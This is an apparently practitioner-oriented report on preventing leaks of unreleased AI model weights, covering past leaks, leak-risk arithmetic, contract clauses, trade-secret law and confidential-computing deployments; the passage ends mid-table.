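Mistral gave its model to a few customers, but gated releases often involve hundreds of recipients or more. Meta offered LLaMA to approved researchers in late February 2023, and a week later, on 3 March, somebody posted a torrent of it on 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the torrent contained all four models, ranging from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. CyberScoop found that one user asked Meta to add the torrent link to its GitHub page.

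US senators later questioned whether Meta should have distributed LLaMA's files at all. *Hawley Meta LLAMA Letter* (2023), written in June as part of a Senate subcommittee's work on AI, contrasted Meta with companies that kept their models centralized. It asked how Meta had assessed the risk and what it was changing now that LLaMA had "unrestrained availability".

Meta sent researchers the weights because it wanted them to help make language models more robust, and people who study how a model works internally need the weights, not just its answers. But many researchers only want to measure a model's errors, and hosted access would have been enough for them. Meta could have sent the weights to a few laboratories that needed them and offered everyone else an account. This would have cost more, and some researchers would have complained of favouritism, but fewer people would have had the file.

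Stability AI's period of restricted access for the first Stable Diffusion was about as short. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (18 August 2022) reported that just over a thousand researchers had received access the previous week. Stability AI said approved researchers would get the weights through Hugging Face. The AI Incident Database dates the reported leak to 17 August, five days before the public launch.

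ActuIA also reported that the model leaked before its public release. The leaker may not have been one of the thousand researchers, because people at the organisations that had worked on the model could also have copied the files.

Stability had the same problem the next year with SDXL 0.9. In early July 2023, the model-sharing site Civitai (2023) reported that testers and some creators in its community had early access, and that the model had leaked to torrent sites. Stability opened the download to everyone around 9 July. It brought back the application form two days later, but accepted every application. At Stability's request, multimodalart, a Hugging Face employee, told a user to remove "the leaked model", and the user deleted a folder of SDXL files. If one of the testers or creators leaked the model, this was an unauthorized release by a recipient, but nobody has confirmed that one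 of them did.

Civitai also warned that malicious files were circulating under the name SDXL. It advised readers never to run a suspicious file in the older ".ckpt" format, which can contain program code as well as numbers. People who want a leaked model have to get it from strangers, some of whom are criminals. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend checking a file's cryptographic signature against the original, according to Help Net Security, but a developer that hasn't published anything has usually given the public nothing to check against. A developer could publish the signature on the first day of a gated stage without releasing the model.

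The leak of Llama 3.1 405B looks similar but may not have involved a recipient. The model reportedly appeared on Hugging Face and 4chan the day before its launch in July 2024. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* gave its size as almost 820 GB, and NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM* gave 763.84 GB. The two figures agree if NewBeeNLP was counting in binary gigabytes, which are about 7% larger, and they are consistent with a full 16-bit copy. NewBeeNLP thought that the owner of a Hugging Face repository had failed to make it private in time. Neither report identifies the owner, which could have been Meta itself or a partner that Meta had trusted with the weights to prepare for launch day.

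Developers that give a popular model to hundreds of approved applicants should plan for the weights to leak in about a week. This may be too pessimistic, since gated releases that never leaked don't make the news, but a developer that needs six months of secrecy shouldn't rely on an application form. Gated access still has some value after a leak, because approved researchers have accepted a licence and a company that builds a product on a torrent copy knows it has no permission.

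No leak of weights by a recipient appears to have been publicly confirmed since then. In late 2026 the worry was more about theft. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on a five-point scale from the research organisation RAND. Companies at that level can withstand ordinary cyberattacks but not espionage by technically advanced states. If two of the richest AI companies are no higher than level three, a typical customer or university is probably lower, which would make its copy easier to steal than the original. The developer loses as much from a theft as from a leak, so it should consider theft when deciding how many copies to send.

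### How the risk grows with the number of recipients

Nobody knows how often recipients leak weights. Suppose that each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking the model in a given year, which means one leak for every 200 recipients, and that each recipient's behaviour is independent of the others'. The chance that one recipient doesn't leak is 99.5%. The chance that none of them leaks is 0.995 multiplied by itself once for each recipient, and the rest is the chance of at least one leak:

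chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here p is the yearly chance per recipient and n is the number of recipients. The result is 4.9% with 10 recipients, 39% with 100, and 99% with 1,000. The table shows how much the result depends on the assumed rate.

| Chance per recipient per year | 10 recipients | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
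| 2% | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |

The developer can also set the number of recipients by the risk it will accept. At 0.5% per recipient, it can have 10 recipients if it accepts a yearly risk of about 5%, or two if it accepts only 1%.

How long recipients keep the weights matters as much as how many recipients there are. If ten recipients keep the weights for three years, the chance of a leak is 14%. If they delete them after three months, it is about 1.2%. Developers should therefore set an end date for every copy, although they can rarely check that a recipient has deleted it.

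The leak of the first Stable Diffusion is a reason to doubt the 0.5% yearly rate. At that rate, 1,000 recipients would have had only a 9% chance of leaking the model within a week. For an even chance of a leak that soon, each recipient would need a yearly rate of about 3.5%. One case is weak evidence, especially since nobody knows whether a researcher was responsible. More likely, the risk is highest early on, because people are most tempted to leak a model while it is new and in demand. A yearly average therefore understates the risk in the first few days.

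The independence assumption is also doubtful. Recipients may store the weights with the same cloud company, employ the same contractor or have the same grievance against the developer, so they tend to leak together or not at all. If each recipient's chance stays at 0.5%, this makes at least one leak less likely than the 39% the formula gives. For 100 recipients, the chance must lie between 0.5%, if they always behave identically, and 50%, if no two ever leak in the same year. The lower chance is not very reassuring, because a shared weakness can expose several copies at once.

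Recipients also differ in how likely they are to leak the weights, which matters more in practice than the correlation. If 99 careful recipients each have a 0.1% chance of leaking and one careless recipient has a 20% chance, the chance of at least one leak is about 27%. Dropping 50 of the careful recipients only reduces it to about 24%, while dropping the careless one reduces it to 9%. A developer with limited time should look for the riskiest recipient instead of trimming the list evenly.

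Counting companies can also mislead, because a university group where two people have the password and a bank where 400 engineers can open the folder each count as one recipient. It is better to apply the formula to the number of people who can copy the file. A customer can reduce the developer's risk without anyone losing access to the model by running it on a server that most employees can use but only a few can copy from.

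### Match the recipients and the form of access to the harm

A developer can start by asking what it would lose if the weights appeared on a torrent site tomorrow, and it should treat that loss as permanent. *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, describes a members-only BitTorrent archive that rewards people for keeping copies of models that might disappear. Members earn four times the usual credit for sharing a model that has only one copy. At the end of November 2026 the archive's catalogue had 33 entries, 23 of which were models altered so that they no longer refuse requests. The archive lists openly published models, but the same method would work just as well for a leaked one.

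If a leak would only make the developer lose control over the release date, it can send weights to many people, as Stability did. It should finish its safety work before sending the first copy, because a leak may turn the gated stage into the public launch. It should also keep that stage short and have the announcement and final licence ready from the first day.

If a leak would reduce the developer's sales or its lead over competitors, the developer should normally offer only hosted access. It should make exceptions only for customers who have shown that they can't do the work over the network or with a public model. Those customers should get an older model for a fixed time, with a short list of named people who can copy it, and a customer who is insulted by these conditions is a poor choice of recipient. The developer should use the calculation above to set the number of exceptions, with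 a leak rate it would defend to its board.

If the model could help people carry out serious cyberattacks or make biological weapons, nobody outside the developer should receive unencrypted weights. Customers and evaluators should use hosted accounts, and the developer should limit how many it issues. Encrypted deployment may become acceptable once someone has shown that it can stop a determined customer from extracting the weights. A government agency with better security than the developer's might justify an exception, but a large contract wouldn't, because the buyer can't compensate the other people a leak would harm.

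## Write the access agreement: what a contract can and cannot do

Once a developer has chosen its recipients, it needs a written agreement with them. A contract binds only the people who agree to it, and most people who end up with a leaked model never did. Trade-secret law can apply to some of them, but only if the developer took reasonable care to keep the model secret. A well-drafted access agreement is good evidence of that care.

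Mistral's published terms for customers who hold its weights are a useful starting point for an access agreement. Mistral AI's *Terms of service*, an undated contract for customers who use its models through a cloud company, has an annex on models whose weights are secret. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), which also cover resellers, took effect in May 2026. In March 2026, Mistral AI (2026) issued extra terms for customers who run its products on their own machines. All three deal with commercial products, so a developer sharing an unreleased model has reason to be stricter.

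### What the agreement covers, and who may handle it

The definition of confidential material should cover whatever a leaker is likely to post. Miqu was a quantized copy, so an employee might have argued that it was not the model the customer had promised to protect. Mistral's older cloud terms extend the customer's duty to any "modified, enhanced, fine-tuned or customized version", which probably includes quantized copies, but an agreement can easily name them. It is safer to define the material by its origin, as "the delivered weights, and any file computed from them, at any precision or in any format", than by a list of file hashes (short codes computed from each file's contents). Hashes prove what the customer received, but they won't identify an altered copy, because changing one number in a file changes its hash. An engineer can check the origin-based wording against a list of every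 file the customer's tests would produce.

Precision also matters in court. According to Mayer Brown's *The Rise of Trade Secret Litigation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the owner of an AI trade secret must be able to describe it with reasonable particularity. Law360's *Untangling the Legal Complexities of Trade Secrets and AI* (2024) reports that owners have already found this difficult. A clause that calls everything confidential won't help them do so.

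The agreement needs a separate rule for outputs. Under the May 2026 terms, customers own what the model produces for them, which suits a product already on sale. Before launch, outputs can show competitors what the model can do, and a competitor with enough of them can use them to train its own model. The developer can make test results confidential until launch and forbid training on outputs, while letting customers keep the documents they need. The definition of confidential information should also cover the model's existence and code name, since a single post about either can prompt other people to look for the model. The developer can easily check for such leaks by searching the web for the code name.

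A clause on permitted users and machines guards against a customer keeping the weights on a shared drive that everyone can open. Mistral's older terms allow access only to listed employees, each with a unique identifier, and forbid any copy outside the cloud company's machines. The developer can compare the list with the access log. The May 2026 terms have no such list. They require the customer to protect the weights at least as strictly as its own secrets of similar sensitivity, which is a weak requirement if the customer is careless with its own files. A separate clause requires reasonable care, but the meaning of that phrase is much easier to dispute than whether a name is on a list.

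The contract should ban redistribution in a separate clause from the duty of confidentiality. Confidentiality clauses, including Mistral's, usually stop applying to information that becomes public through no fault of the recipient. If one customer leaks the model, the others might claim they are free to host it. A separate ban would still bind them, and the developer can check for breaches by testing public services that seem to be running its model.

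The customer must also pass these duties down to the people who do the work. Under the May 2026 terms, employees and consultants may see confidential material only if they have signed obligations at least as strict as the customer's. The older terms also require training. The developer can ask for the signed forms before it sends the weights. It can also ask each named person to sign a short promise directly to the developer, which gives it a contract claim against that person.

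A similar gap exists when another company sells or hosts the model, because the developer may have no contract with the end customer. Mistral addresses this by having customers accept its terms directly. Microsoft's terms for Grok, xAI's model, instead name xAI as a beneficiary with the right to enforce xAI's acceptable use policy.

### Finding out about a leak, and getting the weights back

Without logs, an employee could copy a 40 GB file unnoticed. The agreement should require the customer to record who opened the weights and how much data left the machine, and to keep those records for at least a year. Mistral relies on audits for customers who run its models themselves, and may audit them once a year. Its March terms require ten business days' notice. Its May terms require thirty and apply the audit clause only to customers who buy through resellers. Thirty business days is six weeks,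 which gives a customer ample time to fix or hide violations. That may be acceptable for routine audits, but after a suspected leak the developer should be able to see the logs within a day.

The agreement needs a reporting deadline because customers are tempted to investigate quietly first. Mistral's older terms require notice within 24 hours, even for a suspected "near miss". The March terms also cover suspected leaks, and make the customer pay for reasonable steps to limit the damage. The May terms require immediate notice, but only of an actual disclosure or access. The older terms are better, because a customer that waits for certainty may not report a leak until the model is on a torrent site. The developer can later compare the time of the notice with the time of the first warning sign in the logs. Lower damages for prompt reporting would give customers a reason to report early.

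Deletion is the hardest duty to check. The May terms give customers seven days after the contract ends to destroy their copies and certify that they did. The wording covers copies on the customer's own infrastructure, so it may miss one on an employee's home computer. A useful certificate would list every machine and backup that held the weights and be signed by a named manager, but it still couldn't prove that no other copy exists. Under the older terms, Mistral asks the cloud company to delete customized models, which is more reliable because the customer's staff don't do the deleting.

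### Injunctions and agreed damages

An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, is most useful when someone has copied the weights but hasn't posted them yet. Mistral's older terms could delay one because they require 60 days of negotiation, then talks between senior executives, then the Paris courts for French customers or arbitration for everyone else, with no express exception for emergencies. The access agreement should let the developer go straight to court, and should name a court with power over the customer. Lawyers often add a sentence in which the customer agrees that a leak would cause irreparable harm. This may help, but judges can still decide for themselves. Before signing, the developer can ask a lawyer in the customer's country how quickly a judge there could act.

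Agreed damages are a sum that the customer promises to pay if a leak comes from its copy, and they are useful because the cost of a leak is hard to prove. Mistral's published terms set no such sum, although the May terms remove any limit on liability for breaches of confidentiality. California law, which governs those terms for US customers, generally upholds an agreed sum between businesses unless it was unreasonable when they signed. French law governs them for everyone else, and French judges can reduce a sum that is manifestly excessive. The developer should therefore record how it reached the figure, for example from the sales it expected before competitors caught up. The agreement must also define what proves that a leak came from the customer. In Mistral's older terms, the proof is a report by an independent expert whom Mistral appoints and pays, using marks hidden in each customer's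 copy.

### Trade secrets and people who signed nothing

In the US, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (chapter 90 of the federal criminal code) lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. Information qualifies if it is valuable because others don't have it and the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. EU Directive 2016/943 sets a very similar test and requires "reasonable steps under the circumstances". Member states apply the directive through their own laws, which may give owners more protection.

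Neither text lists the measures that count. Federal Bar Council Quarterly (2025) warns that an owner who neglects them may lose protection altogether. A judge would probably look at who could open the file, what those people had signed, and whether the developer ever checked. A developer that sends weights to hundreds of applicants can still claim a trade secret if each accepted a duty of confidentiality, but the claim is much weaker if they only ticked a box about research use.

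Someone who downloads a leaked model may be liable even if they never signed anything. Under the US act, a person misappropriates a trade secret by acquiring it when they know, or have reason to know, that somebody obtained it by improper means, which include breaking a duty of secrecy. The EU directive similarly covers people who knew or "ought, under the circumstances, to have known" that the secret came from an unlawful disclosure.

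In practice few downloaders will meet both conditions, because the information must still be secret and they must have reason to know about the leak. The earliest downloaders often don't know where the file came from, and once the leak is widely known, the model is so widely available that it is hard to call it secret. US courts have sometimes found that a brief or obscure posting did not destroy a secret, but a popular torrent is neither brief nor obscure. A company has a stronger claim against a small private group that passes the weights around, since its members know what they have and the weights are not yet public.

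Under the directive, a court must lift an injunction once the information is no longer secret, unless the defendant directly or indirectly caused the loss of secrecy. An injunction against the leaker therefore stays in force after the model becomes public. An innocent company that built a product on the model may be able to pay compensation instead of withdrawing the product.

US and European remedies differ in ways that may affect where a developer sues. For a wilful and malicious leak, a US judge can add up to twice the basic damages on top of the basic award. In extraordinary cases, the judge can also order officers to seize copies without warning the holder, which would suit a case where an employee has the weights on a laptop. The US act also applies to foreigners if they did something in the US to further the leak, which might include uploading the file to an American host.

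The rules on whistleblowers differ too. The US act protects people who report a suspected crime in confidence to an official or a lawyer. The directive has a broader exception for revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest, although it is hard to see why that would require publishing an entire model. US employers must give notice of the act's immunity in their confidentiality agreements with employees, individual contractors and consultants. A developer that leaves the notice out of a freelance tester's agreement can't recover extra damages or legal fees from that tester.

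### Why copyright is an unreliable backup

Copyright may not protect weights at all. If it did, it would be far more convenient, because it binds strangers whether or not they knew about the leak, and it survives publication. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) argues that US copyright usually doesn't protect weights. Copyright requires a human author, and although engineers choose the data and the training method, an automated process sets each number. Weights are also largely functional, and copyright doesn't cover a method of operation.

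A serious argument for copyright in model weights is that US courts treat copying a compiled program as infringement, even though few people could read its ones and zeros. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiled program is a translation of code that people wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. Their reply seems right for most models, and Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, also considers copyright in weights unlikely. But there is no settled precedent, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes. EU law may offer another form of protection, because it gives the makers of some databases a separate right that doesn't exist in the US. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are AI Models' Weights Protected Databases* (2024) raised the question of whether weights qualify.

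Downloaders could separately be liable to people who own copyright in the training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that if a model contains a copy of a protected work, downloading the weights makes another copy. The US Copyright Office accepts that weights can contain copies. The High Court in London decided in the Getty case that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an "infringing copy" under UK law, according to IP Defender's *UK Court Rules AI Model Weights Not Infringing Copies*. Neither position gives the developer rights over its own weights.

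Two other US laws that developers might turn to are also weak, according to Henderson and Lemley. The ban on breaking digital locks protects only copyrighted works. The federal anti-hacking law, since the Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), doesn't cover people who misuse access they lawfully had, so an employee allowed to open the weights folder doesn't break that law by posting its contents. The two scholars also warn that federal copyright law may override state contract claims that try to create a private version of copyright. Limits on how people use a model are at greater risk than promises to keep it secret, because breaking a confidence is a different wrong from copying. This is another reason to state the duty of confidentiality expressly.

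### Whom Mistral could have pursued over Miqu

Mistral is not known to have sued anyone over Miqu, so the following is analysis, and it depends on an unpublished contract. The company's older cloud terms cover watermarks, leak investigations and named employees, which closely match the case, but there is no evidence that they applied to this customer. They may not have existed at the time, since Neowin's *Microsoft adds Mistral Small LLM as a new option* dates Microsoft's cloud partnership with Mistral to February, the month after the leak.

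| Possible defendant | Ground | Evidence Mistral would need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee | Disclosing a trade secret in breach of a duty | The customer's access logs and the uploader's account records | Little money to recover, and perhaps no promise to Mistral |
| The customer | Breach of the access agreement | The contract and a mark unique to that customer's copy | Mistral's loss is hard to prove |
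| Hugging Face, the host | Leaving the files up after learning of the breach | A dated notice | No demand for removal is known |
| Downloaders | Acquiring or using a trade secret with reason to know of the leak | What each person knew, and when | The secret was probably gone by the time they knew |

The customer is the best target for a legal claim. If the watermark that Mensch mentioned was different for each customer, it would identify one company. The customer's lawyers would reply that Mistral's own staff could have leaked the same file. Under the older cloud terms, Mistral promises to destroy its own copy of each watermarked version once the customer has it, which answers that objection.

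Damages would still be a problem, because Mistral had already moved on to better models and the leak brought it a lot of admiring publicity. A court might award a reasonable licence fee, but for a few months' use of an old model, that may be less than Mistral's legal costs.

Mistral would need the customer's help to reach the employee, because the watermark could only lead to the company. A US criminal case would be harder still, because prosecutors must prove that the employee intended an economic benefit to someone other than the owner and knew the leak would injure the owner. Mensch's description of the employee as "over-enthusiastic" suggests neither.

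Hugging Face had no obvious reason to know of the breach until Mensch's post on 31 January. US law also protects websites from most civil claims over what their users post. That protection has an exception for intellectual property, but it probably doesn't cover claims under the trade-secret act, because Congress specified that the act doesn't count as an intellectual property law under other statutes.

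Early downloaders have a good excuse, because VentureBeat noted that Mistral was known for releasing models without fanfare, and Miqu could have been another. Later downloaders can point to Mensch's joke about attribution. The US act covers disclosure or use without "express or implied consent", and a chief executive who asks only for credit comes close to implying consent. His remark that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly" would hurt the company's case against every defendant, because they could all ask what reasonable measures Mistral had taken to keep the model secret. A developer that might want to sue should have a lawyer read its first public statement before publishing it.

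The model's origin in Llama 2 would further weaken any trade-secret claim by Mistral. Anyone could download Llama 2, so only what Mistral's own training had changed could be secret. The claim could still succeed, because under the EU directive a combination can be secret even when its components are well known. But Mistral would have to show how much of the model's value came from its own work and how much from Meta's.

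Meta's Llama 2 Community License lets people modify and redistribute the model. As between them and Meta, they own their modifications, and the licence doesn't require them to publish those changes. Mistral was therefore entitled to keep its version private, and the licence gave the employee no right to post Mistral's changes.

However, anyone who passes on a modified Llama 2 must include a copy of its licence, which broadly permits redistribution. If Mistral did this without clearly stating its own restrictions, the customer could reasonably have thought the model was openly licensed. If Mistral left the licence out, it broke its agreement with Meta, which would be awkward if it asked a court to enforce its agreement with the customer. A developer that builds on someone else's open model should send the original licence together with a signed page stating that its own changes are confidential.

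Mistral's only claim worth bringing was probably for breach of contract against the customer, and even that could have cost more than it recovered. Letting the matter go was sensible for an old model, but it would be a poor precedent for a model whose leak would seriously harm the developer.

### Do contracts deter anyone?

People who doubt the value of contracts point out that the leaker is usually anonymous and that the harm is hard to price. Henderson and Lemley found that developers had suspended some accounts but had never sought damages or an injunction in court to enforce their terms of use. Those terms were for the general public, who have less to lose than a corporate customer. Even so, an employer's contract is unlikely to deter an employee who posts a model under an invented name.

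The case for contracts is that they work on the employer. The customer has a name, a bank account and usually a wish to receive the next model, so it has reasons to watch its own staff. How much it will spend on watching them depends on the agreed damages. Suppose that a precaution cuts the customer's yearly chance of a leak from 2% to 0.5%, and that the developer can trace every leak. A customer that cares only about money will pay for the precaution if it costs less than 1.5% of the agreed damages. With damages of $1 million, that is $15,000 a year:

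(2% − 0.5%) × $1,000,000 = $15,000

This amount would pay for restricting a folder to five people and logging what they do, but not for a security engineer. If the developer can trace only half of leaks, the amount falls to $7,500. Contracts are therefore more likely to secure cheap precautions than expensive ones. The developer should write the expensive ones into the agreement as specific duties that it can check before it sends the weights.

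There is no good data on how often a contract leads customers to tighten their security. The argument that it does is more convincing for a bank than for a graduate student or a volunteer tester, who has no staff to supervise and could never pay $1 million. Agreed damages on that scale would be an empty threat to them, and their signature is not enough reason to hand over the weights.

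## Keep a customer from copying the weights in its own systems

A contract gives a customer reasons to guard the weights, but the customer's administrators can still copy them. A developer that has to install a model on a customer's machines can make copying harder with confidential computing. The developer can also limit how much data leaves the machines, although this limit works in fewer places than developers might hope.

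### Why an encrypted file is not enough

Encrypting the weights on disk protects them if someone steals the disk, but does little against the person who runs the server. Techniques for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but they are too slow for large models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Ordinary software therefore has to decrypt the weights and load them into memory to answer a prompt. An administrator with full rights over the server can copy the weights from memory to a new file, or take the decryption key from memory.

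NVIDIA's GPUs, the processors that run most large models, now include confidential computing. NVIDIA says the biggest risk for a company that supplies models is theft by the owner of the infrastructure, who is the customer when the model runs on the customer's premises.

Confidential computing moves the protection into the processor, which encrypts a region of memory with keys that the operating system never gets. An administrator who dumps the memory sees only encrypted data. The processor also turns off debugging tools inside that region and can produce a signed report of the software it has loaded. The developer uses the report to decide whether to hand over the key that decrypts the weights.

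### From a locked file to a running model

A deployment at a customer's site goes roughly like this:

1. **The developer prepares the package.** It builds a virtual machine (a complete computer in software, which runs inside a physical one), signs it, and encrypts the weights separately. It also writes the rules under which a key server may release the key. The virtual machine must not contain any secrets, because the customer can take it apart.
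2. **The customer starts the virtual machine.** The encrypted weights can sit on ordinary disks. At this point the virtual machine can't read them either.
3. **The machine proves its software state.** The processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the result. The GPU adds its own report, which it signs with a private key that the manufacturer fused into the chip. This is called remote attestation.
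4. **The key server checks the proof.** It compares the hashes with a list of approved values. If the customer has changed one file in the virtual machine, its hash no longer matches and the server refuses. The proof also has to include a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old one.
5. **The server releases the key.** The signed report contains a public key that the virtual machine has just created. The server encrypts the model's key with it, and only that virtual machine can decrypt the result. A customer who records the network traffic learns nothing useful.
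6. **The model runs.** The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted link. The customer's staff reach the model through a narrow web interface.
7. **The key expires, or the developer revokes it.** The virtual machine then has to stop and erase what it holds.

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes attestation as the point "where the business agreement becomes enforceable". That fairly describes steps 3 to 5, but step 7 is harder to enforce because the virtual machine already has the weights. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* says that attestation typically happens once, at start-up. If so, revoking the key only prevents the next start, and a customer who never restarts the server can keep using the model. The developer needs a heartbeat, which makes the virtual machine contact the developer's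 server regularly and shut down if the exchange fails. The customer can't remove the heartbeat without changing the software, and changed software would fail attestation at the next start.

Revoking the decryption key makes deletion easier to enforce. The deletion certificates described in the last section depend on the customer's honesty, but an encrypted file left on an old backup is useless once the developer destroys the key.

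The location of the key server matters as much as the cryptography. NVIDIA's published design puts it on the customer's premises, which lets the customer keep working if the internet fails. But whoever can edit the server's rules can approve a machine that leaks the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this danger for a key server in the developer's cloud account, where an intruder with administrator rights could give themselves permission to decrypt with a simple edit. A customer's administrator could do the same to a badly configured server in the customer's building. A developer sharing an unreleased model should run the server itself, log every key release, and consider keeping the server offline except when a customer needs to restart.

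The developer and the customer also have to trust the software in the virtual machine, since it could leak the weights or send the customer's confidential prompts to the developer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting every party read the source code. Each party can also compile it independently and compare the results to check that the finished program matches the code. This is practical if the program is a generic loader with nothing specific to the model.

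Not all of NVIDIA's deployment modes suit a customer's site. One mode, which NVIDIA recommends for AI companies that run dedicated servers, relies on trusting the host machine's administrators. A developer worried about the customer's administrators needs the mode that isolates the virtual machine from the host's software.

### What RAND recommends, and how far these deployments meet it

Much of the current advice on protecting weights goes back to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights, according to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote it. The report also estimates which attackers, from opportunistic criminals to states with large budgets, could carry out each attack.

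For the top two levels, the RAND report strongly recommends confidential computing where it is available, under three conditions. The protected environment must resist physical attacks, it must generate and store the key that encrypts the weights, and an auditor must have checked the code that runs inside it.

A typical customer deployment doesn't meet the second condition, because the key comes from a server outside the protected environment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that keeping the key server inside would meet it. But then the developer couldn't stop the model by withholding the key and would have to rely on the heartbeat.

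The first condition is the bigger problem. Researchers with physical access to servers have defeated some of these protections, and chip makers including Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to stop physical attacks. That may reassure a company renting machines in a well-guarded cloud data centre, but less so when the customer owns the building and can open the server. Confidential computing should therefore stop a curious administrator or an "over-enthusiastic employee" like the one Mistral blamed for Miqu, but a developer shouldn't count on it against a customer with a laboratory and a strong motive.

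RAND has since extended the report in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a parallel scale for protecting the techniques behind a model. The new scale builds on the 2024 levels for weights and does not replace them. According to the paper, access to weights can reveal some of the techniques used to create them, so a developer that ships weights may also be giving away some of those techniques.

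### What the protection costs in speed

Customers often object that confidential computing is slow. Tests from 2025 and 2026 support this objection for older GPUs and unmodified software, but much less for well-configured new machines.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, rented a machine with one H100, a GPU from the generation before NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Running a 7-billion-parameter model in confidential mode cut output by 15%, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens a second (tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write). With a 30-billion-parameter model, output fell by 17.5% and the first token took 28% longer to produce. The paper gives the losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the confidential figure. Those percentages show how much extra capacity a buyer would need to make up the difference.

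Protection slows the H100 more when the machine keeps switching between models. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) found in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* that output was 45–70% higher without protection, so protection reduced it by 31–41%. This was mainly because the machine had to encrypt and decrypt each model on its way to the GPU. Customers who load one model and leave it running mostly avoid this slowdown.

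*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested the newer B200. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in a good result, but they ran each test with protection on and off on the same machine and also reported bad results. With protection on, an 8-billion-parameter model on unmodified software lost 34–39% of its performance. On patched software, a quantized 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU had a median loss of 1.2% and a worst case of 6.5%.

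Protection hardly slowed the GPU's arithmetic, and most of the slowdown on a single GPU came from its communication with the main processor. Each job sent to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer under protection. One common program sent about 185 jobs for each step of output, which added more than 2 milliseconds per step. Programmers can bundle those jobs into one. They can also copy finished tokens in the background so that the GPU doesn't wait. In mid-2026, background copying was not yet standard in the software that most customers would install.

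NVIDIA's own test used eight-GPU B300 machines and a 397-billion-parameter model. NVIDIA claims "up to 98%" of normal speed in the headline, but its table shows losses of 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests.

| Test | GPU | Model and conditions | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 7 billion parameters, 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
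| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 30 billion, 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Several models, swapped in and out | 31–41% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | 8 billion, unmodified software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | 72 billion, quantized, patched software | 1.2% median, 6.5% worst |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | 229 billion, patched software, long answers | About 3% |
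| NVIDIA | B300 | 397 billion, 4 to 256 simultaneous requests | 1.0–7.5% |

Answer length can affect the result as much as the hardware does. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, the 229-billion-parameter model lost about 14% with 256-token answers and about 1% with 2,048-token answers. A bank that uses a model to label documents should expect a loss closer to 14%. The developer should ask for a test on the customer's workload, with the security settings the customer will use. Wang and colleagues had turned off Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts a machine, and Asad and Grunseid measured neither start-up time nor security.

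### Who ships closed models this way

Google offers the clearest commercial example. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in August that Google was bringing its closed Gemini models to customers' own data centres through Google Distributed Cloud, with confidential computing on both the main processors and the GPUs. According to Google Cloud's documentation for the internet-connected version, the customer buys a Dell server with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, in the exact configuration Google has certified, and a Google technician installs the software on site. The model runs in confidential virtual machines, which shut down if their heartbeat to Google stops for more than 30 minutes and stay down until it resumes.

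That lets Google stop a customer's use without the customer's cooperation. But an internet failure longer than half an hour also takes the model offline, which some customers won't accept. SC Media reported that Google also offers an air-gapped version, with no connection to outside networks, and named Singapore government agencies among the early customers. A heartbeat over the internet can't work there, so a developer that agrees to such a deployment should assume that it can't switch the model off remotely.

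According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, Dell and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, use the same approach to protect models on customers' premises, and Deepgram uses it with the security company Fortanix to protect its voice models. These descriptions come from NVIDIA, which sells the technology. They show that businesses will buy protected models, but not that the protection would stop a determined customer from copying the weights.

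Mistral's 2026 terms for customers who hold weights rely on promises and audits instead of locked hardware. The Mistral customer whose employee leaked Miqu evidently had an unencrypted file that ran on other people's machines. An unencrypted file does spare the customer the cost of certified equipment. Few customers will buy an eight-GPU server for a trial of a few months, so encrypted deployment mainly suits those who already have the hardware or plan to stay.

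### Limit how much data can leave

Confidential computing can fail, and the software in the virtual machine may have a flaw that lets someone extract the weights through its web interface. A cap on outgoing data slows the extraction, which gives the developer time to notice. The cap can do this without blocking the model's answers because they are tiny compared with the weights.

Take a model of Miqu's size, 70 billion parameters, which fills 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter and about 35 GB at 4. A connection of 1 gigabit per second carries an eighth of a gigabyte each second:

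140 GB ÷ 0.125 GB per second = 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes

| Copy | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | Under a cap of 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
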